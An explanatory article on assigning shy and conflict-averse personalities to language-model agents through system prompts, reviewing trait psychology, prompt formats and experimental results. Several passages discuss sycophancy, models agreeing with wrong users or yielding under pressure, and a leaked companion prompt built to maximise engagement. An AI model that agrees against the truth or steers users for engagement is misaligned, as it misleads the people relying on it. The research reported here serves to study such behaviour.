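# Shy and conflict-averse AI agents: assigning personality traits through system prompts

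## Shyness, conflict aversion and the system prompt

A system prompt is the text that a developer places before a conversation to tell a language model what it is and how to behave. Most of this text covers practical matters, such as the company's name or topics to avoid, but some system prompts also assign a character. A trait instruction such as "You are shy and you hate arguments" gives the model a lasting disposition, while a behavioural rule such as "apologise before disagreeing" specifies what to do in a particular situation. Traits, rules, role and backstory together make up a persona. A timid persona matters more once the model works as an agent, sending messages or calling tools over several steps to reach a goal, because a shy agent may fail to ask, object or bargain where another agent would.

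People write such instructions for different reasons. Medical teachers want simulated patients who volunteer little, so that students practise drawing them out. Makers of companion apps and games want characters with distinct personalities, and shy characters have long been popular. Developers who assign several agents to one task sometimes give each a different temperament, hoping to get different opinions.

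Social scientists want to use language models as stand-ins for people. Real mediation, for instance, is mostly confidential, so *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models play the parties to 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court, producing more than 14,000 simulated mediations. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such stand-ins behave like the people they replace.

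### How an agent works

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program that runs it must send the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far, every time. The model responds with either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search this database" or "send this email". The program delivers the message or runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the conversation, and calls the model again, until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The model therefore receives the trait instruction again at every step, before a conversation that keeps getting longer.

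The experiment by Kwon and colleagues is a small example of the loop. Two agents, a buyer and a seller, have a dispute over a sports jersey that the buyer ordered online for a sick nephew. Each agent's prompt contains a personality profile throughout. At every turn, an agent receives the other's last message and then continues talking, submits an offer, or accepts or rejects the other's offer. It can also walk away if the talks reach deadlock. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were several generations old by late 2026, but the loop has not changed.

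The model inside the loop already has a default character, which appears when nobody assigns a persona. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which leaves it able to continue almost anything in almost any voice. In post-training, they train it on examples of good replies, then reward the replies that people or automatic graders score highly, until it behaves as a helpful and harmless assistant. This default assistant is obliging. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) opens with the well-known finding that models trained on human feedback tend to agree with users who are wrong and to give way under pushback. A system prompt that tells the model to avoid conflict is therefore instructing a model that already tends to do so.

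### Shyness

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, and extraversion covers energy and ease in company. Agreeableness is roughly kindness and willingness to cooperate, and neuroticism is proneness to worry and distress. A common measure is the Big Five Inventory, which PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* gives in full. People rate 44 short statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score for each trait is the average of its ratings.

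Shyness has no scale of its own in the inventory. Agreeing with the item "Is sometimes shy, inhibited" lowers the extraversion score. A longer questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, instead treats shyness or social anxiety as a facet of neuroticism, as listed in *Interaction between personality traits and cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers of Alzheimer’s disease pathology*. The two questionnaires differ because shyness is related to both traits. In *Does shyness vary according to attained social roles?*, Van Zalk, Lamb and Rentfrow (2017) combined introversion and neuroticism into one score, which correlated highly with other measures of social fear among 211 British adults.

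Anxiety separates a shy person from an introvert. In *Development of a shyness scale for Chinese high school students*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) define shyness as discomfort and inhibition in social situations, with too much attention on oneself and a fear of being judged badly. An introvert may enjoy an evening alone and feel no fear at a party, while a shy person may badly want to join in but hold back.

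The research behind this distinction goes back to Cheek and Buss, who argued in 1981 that shyness and sociability (the wish for company) are separate traits. People can be high or low in each, which gives the four types described in *Shyness and Sociability Revisited* (Poole and Schmidt, 2020): sociable, unsociable, avoidant shy and conflicted shy. Conflicted shy people want company but fear it. Cheek and Buss had young adults of all four types meet in an unfamiliar social situation, and the conflicted shy behaved more anxiously than the other three groups, according to *Revisiting shyness and sociability* (Tang, Beaton and colleagues, 2014).

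Shyness and sociability are separate traits, but they are related. On the short questionnaires in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Shyness and Sociability Scales for Adults (authorized English version)*, they correlate at about −0.50, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation. Shyness overlaps even more with introversion. *A new approach to measuring individual differences in sensitivity to facial expressions* cites a sample of 152 young adults in which shyness correlated −0.67 with extraversion and 0.51 with neuroticism. After a correction for measurement error, the correlation with extraversion becomes −0.82, close in size to the 0.85 limit that some researchers use for calling two scales distinct. Most shy people are therefore introverted, and fear is what distinguishes shyness from introversion.

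HEXACO, an alternative to the Big Five with a sixth dimension for honesty and humility, draws the same distinction more plainly. In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, Lee and Ashton give extraversion one scale for social boldness, on which low scorers feel shy or awkward when they lead or speak in public, and another for sociability, on which low scorers prefer to be alone.

A prompt writer who wants a shy agent but types "introverted" has asked for a different trait. An introverted agent should say little and be at ease about it, while a shy agent should have something to say but hesitate to say it. The human definition of shyness carries over only partly to agents, because much of it concerns feelings. Huang and colleagues divide shyness into withdrawal, negative thoughts about oneself and unpleasant emotion. An observer can watch an agent withdraw, but sees only what the agent writes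 about its thoughts and emotions, and a model can write "I feel nervous" without any other change in its behaviour.

### Conflict aversion

Conflict aversion is a tendency to yield, hedge or withdraw to avoid open disagreement. Its core is high agreeableness. In the NEO-PI-R, the compliance facet of agreeableness measures how a person responds to interpersonal conflict. HEXACO's flexibility scale is closer to conflict aversion, since, according to Lee and Ashton, high scorers avoid arguments and go along with other people's suggestions even when these may be unreasonable. But people may give way out of warmth or because the matter is trivial. Conflict aversion therefore also requires some anxiety about what the disagreement will bring.

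Shyness and conflict aversion both involve anxiety but otherwise differ. Someone can be shy with strangers but stubborn in writing, and many outgoing people cannot stand arguments.

The usual terms for describing conflict-averse behaviour come from the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument, a 30-item questionnaire that Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann began drafting in 1971. It sorts behaviour in a conflict into five styles according to assertiveness (how hard people press for their own needs) and cooperativeness (how far they try to meet the other side's). *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management* (Völker, Schlegel and Mortillaro, 2025) uses a test that applies these styles to concrete situations. In one item, you have a meeting in ten minutes when a colleague you like tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects.

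| Style | Assertiveness | Cooperativeness | Response to the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | Cancel the meeting and start on the handover of his projects at once |
| Collaborating | High | High | Bring him along to the meeting with your supervisor and plan the handover together |
| Compromising | Medium | Medium | Listen until he is calmer, at the risk of being late |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Say you are sorry, but the meeting matters and you may find time another day |
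| Accommodating | Low | High | Cancel the meeting, take him for coffee and ask what you can do |

Avoiding and accommodating are the two unassertive styles, and they are easy to confuse because giving in is also a quick way out of an argument. Kilmann (2011), in *Celebrating 40 Years with the TKI Assessment*, separates them by whose needs are met. You have accommodated if the other person gets what he wanted and you do not, and avoided if neither of you does. In the jersey dispute, an accommodating seller would pay the refund and apologise, while an avoiding seller would walk away, leaving the buyer without a refund and the seller with the bad reviews. Both sellers are conflict-averse, but measuring only "agreement reached" would put them at opposite ends of the scale.

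Kilmann also describes good avoiding as leaving a conflict on purpose to gather information, to let tempers cool, or because the issue turns out not to matter. Bad avoiding is leaving an important issue alone because confrontation is uncomfortable. An agent that writes "I need to check the order history before I answer" has postponed a disagreement, but that alone doesn't show that it is conflict-averse.

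These styles are only weakly linked to the Big Five. *Personality traits and Conflict resolution styles*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 5,337 participants, found that agreeable people lean towards both avoiding and obliging (another word for accommodating), and that neurotic people lean towards avoiding. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Personality and Preferred Conflict Style* (Dunaetz, 2018), an earlier and smaller analysis of six studies, linked avoiding to high neuroticism and low extraversion, among other traits, which is close to the profile of a shy person. Völker and colleagues quote meta-analytic correlations of 0.14 to 0.21 between the two unassertive styles and agreeableness, and of 0.05 to 0.19 with neuroticism.

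Their own data are more discouraging. They grouped 1,104 people by the styles they preferred across 20 workplace conflicts. The groups, which included 200 avoiders and 157 accommodators, barely differed in personality. Someone who writes "very agreeable and rather anxious" into a prompt and expects the agent to back down is relying on a connection that would predict little about any particular person. If the agent then backs down every time, it has followed the instruction but no longer resembles an agreeable, anxious person.

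Jain and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. One of the characters they gave to Google's Gemma 2 agrees to escape the social risk of disagreement. They built it from HEXACO facets, raising flexibility and anxiety and lowering prudence, the habit of deliberating before acting, and ran it through 948 situations involving social pressure, changing only the system prompt. They expected this character to respond with hedged, cautious deference, a third option besides yielding and leaving, in which the agent stays in the conversation but never quite commits itself.

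### Questionnaire answers, wording and choices

An assigned trait can show in three places. Suppose an agent with a shy persona has to finish a budget but is missing one figure. A manager in another department has the figure, but the agent has never contacted this manager.

- **Questionnaire answers.** Before the task, a researcher gives the agent the Big Five Inventory, and it rates "Is sometimes shy, inhibited" at 5. Answers of this kind are the agent's self-report.
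- **Wording.** The agent writes to the manager, and the message opens with an apology for the interruption and closes by insisting that there is no hurry.
- **Choices.** The agent never writes to the manager. It takes last year's figure from an old report and fills in the budget with that.

The budget comes out different only in the last case. The three need not go together. An agent could rate itself at 5, apologise in every line and still write to the manager four times in one morning. Which of them matters depends on the use. Soft wording may be enough for a game character, but a simulated patient who stammers and then lists every symptom at the first question gives a student no practice in drawing a patient out.

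Kilmann raises a similar doubt about people, asking of every such questionnaire whether it captures actual behaviour or only "looking good". But people at least have a history of behaviour to draw on when they answer. An agent that read the word "shy" in its prompt a few lines earlier can answer the shyness item correctly by repeating the prompt.

Wording and choice are harder to separate in a negotiation, because many of the moves, such as threats, are made by talking. Kwon and colleagues measure the two separately. They label each turn of the conversation as cooperative, neutral or competitive, so that a concession counts as cooperative and a threat as competitive. They also record whether the agent accepted an offer, whether it walked away, and how much the final deal was worth to it. The two measures can differ, since a seller can sound conciliatory in every message and still refuse the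 refund until the turns run out.

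## How trait instructions are written

Suppose a company has an agent that buys office furniture, and the agent's developer wants it to be shy and averse to conflict. The agent has £17,000 to spend on 200 chairs. A supplier quotes £90 a chair, which comes to £18,000. The agent asks for 10 per cent off, and the supplier replies that the price is fixed.

The agent could pay the full price and overspend, ask again, try another supplier, or go back to the manager who set the budget. Which of these it does depends partly on how the developer has put "shy and averse to conflict" into words. One way is a list of adjectives:

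> You buy furniture for a company. You are very timid, very quiet, very self-conscious, very anxious, very cooperative and very agreeable.

Another is a backstory:

> You have bought furniture for the same company for nine years. In your first month you pressed a supplier about a late delivery. He shouted at you, and your manager had to ring him to apologise. You still rehearse every phone call, and you are relieved when people answer by email.

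Or the developer can skip the character and write rules:

> Apologise for the trouble before you ask a supplier for anything. If a supplier refuses a discount, thank them and do not ask again. If the price is over budget, tell your manager and wait for an answer.

The adjectives leave almost everything to the model. A "cooperative" agent could cooperate with the supplier by paying £18,000 or with its employer by keeping to the budget. A timid agent probably won't ask twice, but it might just as easily leave for another supplier without replying as pay up. The first response is avoiding and the second is accommodating, and nothing in the list favours either.

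The backstory explains the fear and hints that the buyer finds email easier than the phone. The model still has to infer whether being shouted at taught the buyer never to press a supplier, or to press gently and in writing. Nine years in the job also suggest that the buyer knows what a chair should cost and has other suppliers to write to.

With the rules, the agent doesn't have to infer how to respond to a refusal. It thanks the supplier, doesn't ask again and reports to the manager. But the rules don't cover what to do if the supplier offers 3 per cent, and apart from the opening apology the agent may sound completely relaxed.

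The right choice depends on the developer's goal. Someone writing a game character or a simulated patient wants the behaviour, and a rule is the most direct way to get it. A researcher testing whether shy agents give in more easily can't use the third version, because the prompt already contains the instruction to give in.

### Adjectives in nine strengths

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented way to write a trait as adjectives. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The method is based on the lexical hypothesis, an old idea in psychology which holds that ordinary language has words for the important differences between people. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled 70 adjectives in opposed pairs,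 such as silent and talkative, that group into the Big Five traits when people use them to rate personality. The method turns that list into prompts as follows.

1. Assign each pair to one of the Big Five and, where possible, to one of the 30 narrower facets in the IPIP-NEO, a free questionnaire with 300 items. "Timid" and "bold", for example, mark the two ends of assertiveness, a facet of extraversion. Where Goldberg's list had gaps, a psychometrician wrote more adjectives, which brought the total to 104.
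2. Choose one of nine strengths. Level 1 is "extremely timid", level 2 "very timid", level 3 "timid" and level 4 "a bit timid". Level 5 is "neither timid nor bold", and levels 6 to 9 climb from "a bit bold" to "extremely bold".
3. String together the adjectives for the trait at that strength. A level 4 prompt for extraversion describes a person who is a bit introverted, a bit silent, a bit timid and so on.
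4. Put a short, irrelevant biography in front (one person likes to remodel homes) and tell the model to respond in a way that matches the description.

To check the result, the researchers gave the model the IPIP-NEO, presenting each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the five possible ratings instead of having it write an answer. Five traits at nine levels gave 45 profiles, each combined with 50 biographies, for a total of 2,250 prompts and 675,000 ratings per model.

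The scores followed the adjectives closely. In 11 of the 12 models, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the questionnaire score averaged at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that a higher level always brought a higher score. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B had a median extraversion of 1.07 at the lowest level and 4.98 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores changed less in small models. Llama 2-Chat 7B's neuroticism score rose only from 2.97 at "extremely easygoing" to 3.50 at "extremely anxious". All of these models, including GPT-4o, were old by late 2026.

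A shy, conflict-averse agent needs a combination of low extraversion (timid, silent), high neuroticism (anxious, self-conscious) and high agreeableness (cooperative, humble). Serapio-García and colleagues tested such combinations by setting all five traits to a high or low extreme in the same prompt, in all 32 possible arrangements. These prompts controlled each trait less strongly than prompts that set one trait at a time, in every model. In Flan-PaLM 8B, the gap between the lowest and highest agreeableness shrank from 1.75 points to 0.64. The loss was smaller in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, where the prompts still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average.

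These scores are only self-reports. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) found across 25 models that even stable self-reports failed to predict what the models did. Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media updates from the same 2,250 prompts, and a separate program estimated the writer's personality from the text. The trait level set in the prompt correlated with that estimate at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. So the adjectives change a model's wording as well as its self-reports. This test doesn't show whether they also change its choices, because writing a status update doesn't require the model to make a decision or respond to anyone.

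Flan-PaLM's updates for an extreme introvert expressed discomfort in social situations, which is a sign of shyness rather than introversion. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the training text links certain traits to certain kinds of people. But the prompt listed "timid" next to "introverted", so the model was in effect instructed to be shy. A prompt for a calm introvert based on this list would need to leave out "timid".

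Other researchers have since adopted the method. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) places the adjectives at the start of the system prompt, where a developer would put them, and sets one trait at a time before measuring the model's risk-taking. *SAC* (2025) splits the intensity of a trait into frequency, depth, threshold, effort and willingness, each rated from 1 to 5, with separate adjectives for every level. The split makes sense for shyness because "very shy" can describe both an agent that is slightly awkward in every message and one that is normally at ease but occasionally avoids writing at all.

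### Scores and life stories

Some developers specify traits as numbers instead. Kruijssen and Emmons (2025), in *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, created ten trading agents, each with a profile in its system prompt. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, which gave a score from 1 to 5 for every Big Five trait. The agents then took two personality tests. On a combined measure of how well the results matched the profiles, where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's o1 reached 0.79, GPT-4o and o3-mini 0.78, and GPT-4o mini 0.63.

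Besides the trait scores, each of these agents' profiles described a communication style, goals, a life story and trading habits such as tolerance for risk, so the experiment can't show how a model would respond to the scores alone. It also didn't test the trading. The agent closest to shy had an extraversion of 1 and a neuroticism of 5, but a middling agreeableness of 3. None of the ten agents had all three traits that the furniture buyer needs.

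Bare scores would describe that buyer poorly because neuroticism covers anger as well as worry. Serapio-García and colleagues use "angry" and "irritable" for its high end, along with "anxious" and "nervous". A model given "neuroticism: 5" could reasonably produce a buyer who loses his temper when the supplier refuses.

A life story makes a trait instruction more specific. *PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives each character five trait scores from 0 to 100 and a life story that covers education, life experience, social and economic position, and culture. It also describes eight settings, including work, family, friendship and dealings with strangers, and specifies the roles, norms and stakes in each. Describing settings separately suits shyness well, since many shy people are at ease with their family but struggle to talk to strangers, and a single score can't express the difference.

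Meng and Chen went beyond prompting and used the material to train small models. The full method moved a one-billion-parameter model's questionnaire scores 11.69 points closer to their targets on the 100-point scale. A three-billion-parameter model, which had started closer, improved by 0.93 points.

*PsyAgent*'s histories are synthetic. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) instead proposes using an interview whose questions follow the procedures psychologists use to build questionnaires. A narrative of the answers replaces the adjectives in the prompt. In three experiments, this made the variation among simulated people more like the variation among real people, and it helped to predict behaviour related to personality. That variety matters to a social scientist who needs 500 simulated shy people, because using the prompt "You are very shy"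 500 times will tend to produce the same person each time.

### Rules from criticism

People who know shy behaviour well may still be unable to describe it to a model. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets counsellors react to a simulated patient instead of writing its prompt. The counsellor describes a patient, then chats with GPT-4 playing that patient. The counsellor can praise, criticise or rewrite any reply, and a language model turns this feedback into a general rule for the patient to follow from then on.

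In the tool's example for this model, a helper tells a patient who feels like a failure that he is capable and energetic. The patient thanks the helper and feels much better. The criticism is that real patients don't cheer up so quickly, and the resulting rule is to respond to encouragement with hesitancy and doubt.

Louie and colleagues asked 25 counsellors to recreate, as an AI patient, a difficult person they had once supported. The first version of each patient used only the counsellor's description. Some descriptions included "not talkative" or "reluctant", but these patients still explained their problems fluently and accepted help at once. This is the study's clearest evidence that trait words do little to change the model's default character. The counsellors then added 123 rules in all, with a median of five per patient. Fourteen patients got a rule to be brief, and 14 got one to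 show mistrust or hesitation about seeking help.

Both the counsellors and five outside judges rated the two versions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Own counsellor, description only | Change with rules | Outside judges, description only | Change with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 5.24 | +0.80 | 5.32 | +0.31 |
| Ready as a training partner | 5.16 | +0.64 | 5.05 | +0.39 |
| Challenging | 4.52 | +1.00 | 2.13 | +0.22 |

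The outside judges' figures are more trustworthy than the counsellors'. The counsellors knew which patient had their rules and always met it second, after a session with the plain version. The judges read transcripts without knowing which version was which, and they still found the patients with rules more authentic and more useful. In the last row, which for the judges covers whether the patient challenged the counsellor, the gain was too small to rule out chance. That measure matters most for a reluctant patient, and both versions scored low on it.

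One patient from the pilot tests was a college student with social anxiety, who struggles to make friends and panics in groups. The counsellor's comments led to four rules for this student:

- Describe the physical signs of the emotion.
- Agree to try an activity that the helper suggests, even after some hesitation.
- Don't answer in numbered lists.
- Talk through specific situations that cause anxiety, and picture using the new techniques in them.

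None of these rules makes the student say less. The rule about lists removes a habit of the default assistant, and two of the others make the patient more willing than the description alone might. Rules written in response to criticism fix whatever bothered the expert in one conversation, and they do not add up to a definition of the trait. Experts also want different fixes. Of the 25 patients in the main study, 12 got a rule to seek solutions actively, and 3 got a rule not to.

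In the pilot, Louie and colleagues rated 276 replies and found that 55 broke a rule or didn't fit the conversation. GPT-4 had trouble following rules when there were many of them or when one rule had several parts. It also applied rules in the wrong situation, such as responding hesitantly to encouragement that nobody had given. The furniture buyer could make the same mistake and back off when the supplier has only asked about the delivery date.

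One remedy is to have the model check each reply after writing it. The model turns the rules into yes-or-no questions, sets aside those that don't apply at that point in the conversation, answers the rest, and rewrites the reply if any answer is no. In a test on 40 replies chosen because they were faulty, counsellors found that this improved rule-following in 35 per cent of cases and worsened it in 5 per cent, and they rated the rest as ties. The method requires extra calls to the model at every turn.

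### Triggers and rates

The instruction "Apologise before you ask for anything" tells an agent when to apologise, but shyness is a matter of degree. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated customers for testing customer-service agents, and specified how often each customer should hedge, apologise or ask questions. They wrote one of their eight personas, the Anxious Inquirer, in two ways.

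The label version resembles an ordinary persona prompt. It describes the customer as hesitant, repetitive, apologetic and in need of reassurance, lists motives such as avoiding a costly mistake, and adds a few typical sentences. The other version is a structured file:

- **State.** The customer is anxious from the start, has little certainty and claims no authority.
- **Triggers.** Four events upset the customer, each with a number for how much. A company policy that stands in the way counts 5, a vague answer or a repeated question 4, and being rushed 3.
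- **Rates.** Hedging, polite phrases and questions are all high, and message length is medium.
- **Withholding.** The customer gives full details only after some reassurance.
- **Contract.** A block of "must" and "must not" rules turns the style into commands and forbids the habits of a helpful assistant.

For the furniture buyer, a file like this could give a refused discount a trigger value of 5 and set hedging to high. These settings would determine the tone of the next message, but the buyer would still need a rule for deciding whether to pay or look elsewhere.

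Konnelly and colleagues tested both versions of all eight personas on ten models, in 4,103 conversations. To avoid relying on another model's opinion, they counted features such as hedging and checked whether the personas that were supposed to show more of each feature did so. A score of 1 means the personas' order on a feature matched the specification perfectly, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means the order was reversed.

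| Model playing the customer | Labels | Structured file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The file helped six of the ten models, counting a voice version of GPT-4o. It had almost no effect on Google's Gemini models or its open model Gemma, and more reasoning effort barely changed that. Developers therefore can't assume that a format will work across different companies' models, or that a stronger model will play the part better.

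The file is also longer than the labels and contains outright commands, so the rates may not explain all of the improvement. To check this, Konnelly and colleagues removed the contract in a test on GPT-5 mini. The score for following the specification fell from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 that the labels had reached in the same comparison, so the rates accounted for most of the improvement there. The contract mattered more for keeping the personas distinct, which they measured by whether two conversations with the same persona resembled each other more than conversations with different personas. Removing the contract eliminated about two thirds of the improvement on that measure.

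Politeness hardly changed between the two versions, since a helpful assistant is polite anyway. Thanks and apologies are therefore poor evidence that an instruction to be shy has had any effect, even though they are the first things a developer would look for.

Models could score high without sounding like real customers. They met their politeness quota by repeating "Thank you so much!" and put "um" at the start of sentences. The anxious customer also tended to blur into another persona, the technophobe. All the measures concern style. The instruction for the Anxious Inquirer to hold back details until reassured is arguably the shyest in the file, but it concerns a choice rather than style, and nobody counted whether the models followed it.

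### Persona prompts in products

Companies rarely publish the personas in their products. In August 2025, however, the website of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, accidentally exposed the prompts behind several of its characters. The OECD lists the case in its public record of AI incidents as *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025).

According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, Grok's personas included a doctor, a therapist, a conspiracy theorist and Ani, an anime girlfriend. The conspiracy theorist's prompt combines adjectives, backstory and a rule within a few lines. It gives the character "an ELEVATED and WILD voice" and describes it as crazy and suspicious of everything. It then adds habits, such as spending long hours on the forum 4chan, and ends with an instruction to keep the human engaged by asking follow-up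 questions.

MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reported in July 2025 that Ani's instructions describe her as "expressive" and "codependent" and tell her to initiate sexual talk. They also contain a trigger that makes her more explicit after a certain level of engagement. "Codependent" is as vague as "timid" is for the furniture buyer, since it could mean that Ani agrees with everything the user says or that she sulks when the user goes out.

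These characters are loud, but mixing forms in the same way would cause trouble in a quiet character's prompt. The rule about follow-up questions has little to do with a taste for conspiracies and serves the company, which wants users to keep talking. In a shy companion's prompt, the same rule would work against the trait in every message. The model would have to choose between a vague adjective and a concrete command, and the patients in *Roleplay-doh* suggest that it would follow the command.

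### Balanced wording

Trait words also express approval or disapproval. In the list Serapio-García and colleagues use, the low end of extraversion includes "unfriendly" and "gloomy", and the low end of agreeableness includes "unkind" and "dishonest". An agent prompted with such words may behave badly because they describe a bad person, regardless of the agent's level of agreeableness. In 2026, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu found this problem with words like "cold" and "harsh".

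In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) give every personality one strength and one drawback, described in neutral words. Their agreeable agent is warm, cooperative and quick to adopt a partner's suggestions, but "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". Their neurotic agent notices risks early and double-checks its work, but can become anxious or discouraged under pressure. Neither description mentions age, sex or background, details that could introduce stereotypes of their own.

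The descriptions gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the intended traits. On a ten-item questionnaire, the neurotic agent scored 4.80 for neuroticism, compared with an average of 2.24 for the others, and the agreeable agent scored 4.40 for agreeableness, compared with 3.50. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, read short texts by the agents without seeing their descriptions and ranked them the same way. But it also rated the neurotic agent 6.67 out of 7 for conscientiousness because of all the double-checking, a strength that Wang and colleagues had added to make the description of neuroticism fair.

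Wang and colleagues used the descriptions to test which personality an agent would pick as a partner. A host agent received a task and six candidates, and was told that all six were equally capable. Hosts without a personality picked the conscientious candidate in 103 of 150 trials, the open one in 33 and the neurotic one in 14. They chose the neurotic candidate mostly for analytical work where its vigilance seemed useful. No host picked the agreeable candidate in any of the 375 trials, which included trials where the host had a personality too. The hosts' stated reasons suggest that they saw its reluctance to disagree as a liability. Each description gave one strength and one drawback, but this didn't make the descriptions balanced, because some drawbacks matter more than others for a given task. The study tested one model with one wording for each trait, so it can't show whether the hosts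 disliked agreeable partners in general or only the clause about reluctance to disagree.

A balanced version of the furniture buyer might read:

> You are patient and considerate, and suppliers enjoy dealing with you. You find it hard to press someone who has said no, even when it would help.

This wording is fairer than "very timid" and fits the fixed-price case much better. It fits almost too well, because its second sentence nearly restates the rule against asking again as a description. An agent that stops asking for the discount after reading it may have acted out a shy character or simply followed an instruction.

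## How the model represents an assigned trait, and how training pulls against it

Some researchers study the numbers a model computes as it reads the prompt, not just the text it writes. This requires an open model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training sets). Most of the evidence therefore comes from Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo rather than from the stronger models whose weights companies keep private.

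### Activations and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the earlier text. The numbers at any layer are called activations. The last layer's activations determine which token the model is likely to write next. Gemma 2 9B, which Jain and colleagues used to study sycophancy, has 42 layers and a list of 3,584 numbers for each token.

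Researchers treat the model's whole list of numbers as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, because a trait such as shyness rarely corresponds to one number. A trait can appear as a direction in that space. If a shy prompt always shifts the point in the same direction relative to a neutral prompt, that direction represents shyness, or at least the shy prompt.

A linear probe is a simple test for such a direction. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a cut-off. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. If it works, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

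Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted a probe to distinguish 800 true statements from 800 false ones, then had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With only a system prompt, the model answered every question about its identity in character. But the probe's scores showed little change in what the model represented as true, although false claims the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected. Training the model on a character's outlook had a larger effect. It raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs by 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

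A conflict-averse agent might likewise tell a customer "you're right" while its activations still represent the customer's claim as false. This is a guess, because Sturgeon and colleagues studied characters with outdated beliefs, not timid ones.

### Three reasons for giving in

Jain and colleagues wrote three personas that tend to agree with other people. The conflict-avoidant persona does so because it fears a backlash, the warm one because it wants harmony, and the ingratiating one because it wants approval. A fourth prompt, the baseline, describes a thoughtful and balanced person who sticks to an opinion when it seems correct.

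GPT-4o mini generated the 948 situations by combining eight settings, such as work, family and medicine, with eight kinds of pressure, including flattery, authority and the risk of conflict. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. All three agreeable personas thank the doctor without mentioning her doubts. The baseline also thanks him, but then asks to discuss the treatment plan.

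The researchers ran every situation with all four prompts and recorded the activations at the last token, in six of the layers. The situation itself accounted for most of what they recorded. Two personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. To isolate the persona, the researchers calculated a deviation vector for each run:

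> deviation vector = activation with the persona − activation with the baseline, in the same situation

The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs have in common and leaves the shift that the persona causes. A linear probe distinguished the personas without error from layer 14 onward, the earliest layer recorded. At layer 18, a clustering algorithm also separated them perfectly without using labels.

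A probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt's wording, because each persona had only one fixed prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 more scenarios with no persona prompt, where the situation supplied the motive. Each scenario involved a vulnerable friend, a chance of promotion, an angry opponent or, for the baseline, nothing at stake. A new probe separated the three motives for giving in with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. But each motive had its own kind of situation, so this probe may have detected the subject matter rather than the motive.

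A better test fits the probe on the persona prompts and applies it to scenarios that have no persona prompt. At layer 22, the probe was right 45 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. After the researchers corrected for the constant shift that any persona prompt causes, accuracy rose to 81.7 per cent. This is the study's best evidence that a conflict-avoidant prompt produces some of the same internal pattern as a threatening situation.

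The pattern may still have little effect on the model's output. When the researchers removed each persona's main directions from the activations, the model's next-token predictions barely changed. The effect was less than 7 per cent of that of deleting the layer's whole output.

The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each persona was the baseline's nearest neighbour, first by activations and then by the text of the replies. The last two show how often a judge model identified the persona from a reply. The judges had five options, the fifth being a blunt persona that never softens a correction.

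| Persona | Nearest to baseline, activations | Nearest to baseline, text | Identified by GPT-4o mini | Identified by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 8.6% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 32.7% |
| Ingratiating | 6.8% | 54.2% | 72.0% | 80.4% |
| Conflict-avoidant | 84.7% | 20.8% | 18.7% | 39.3% |

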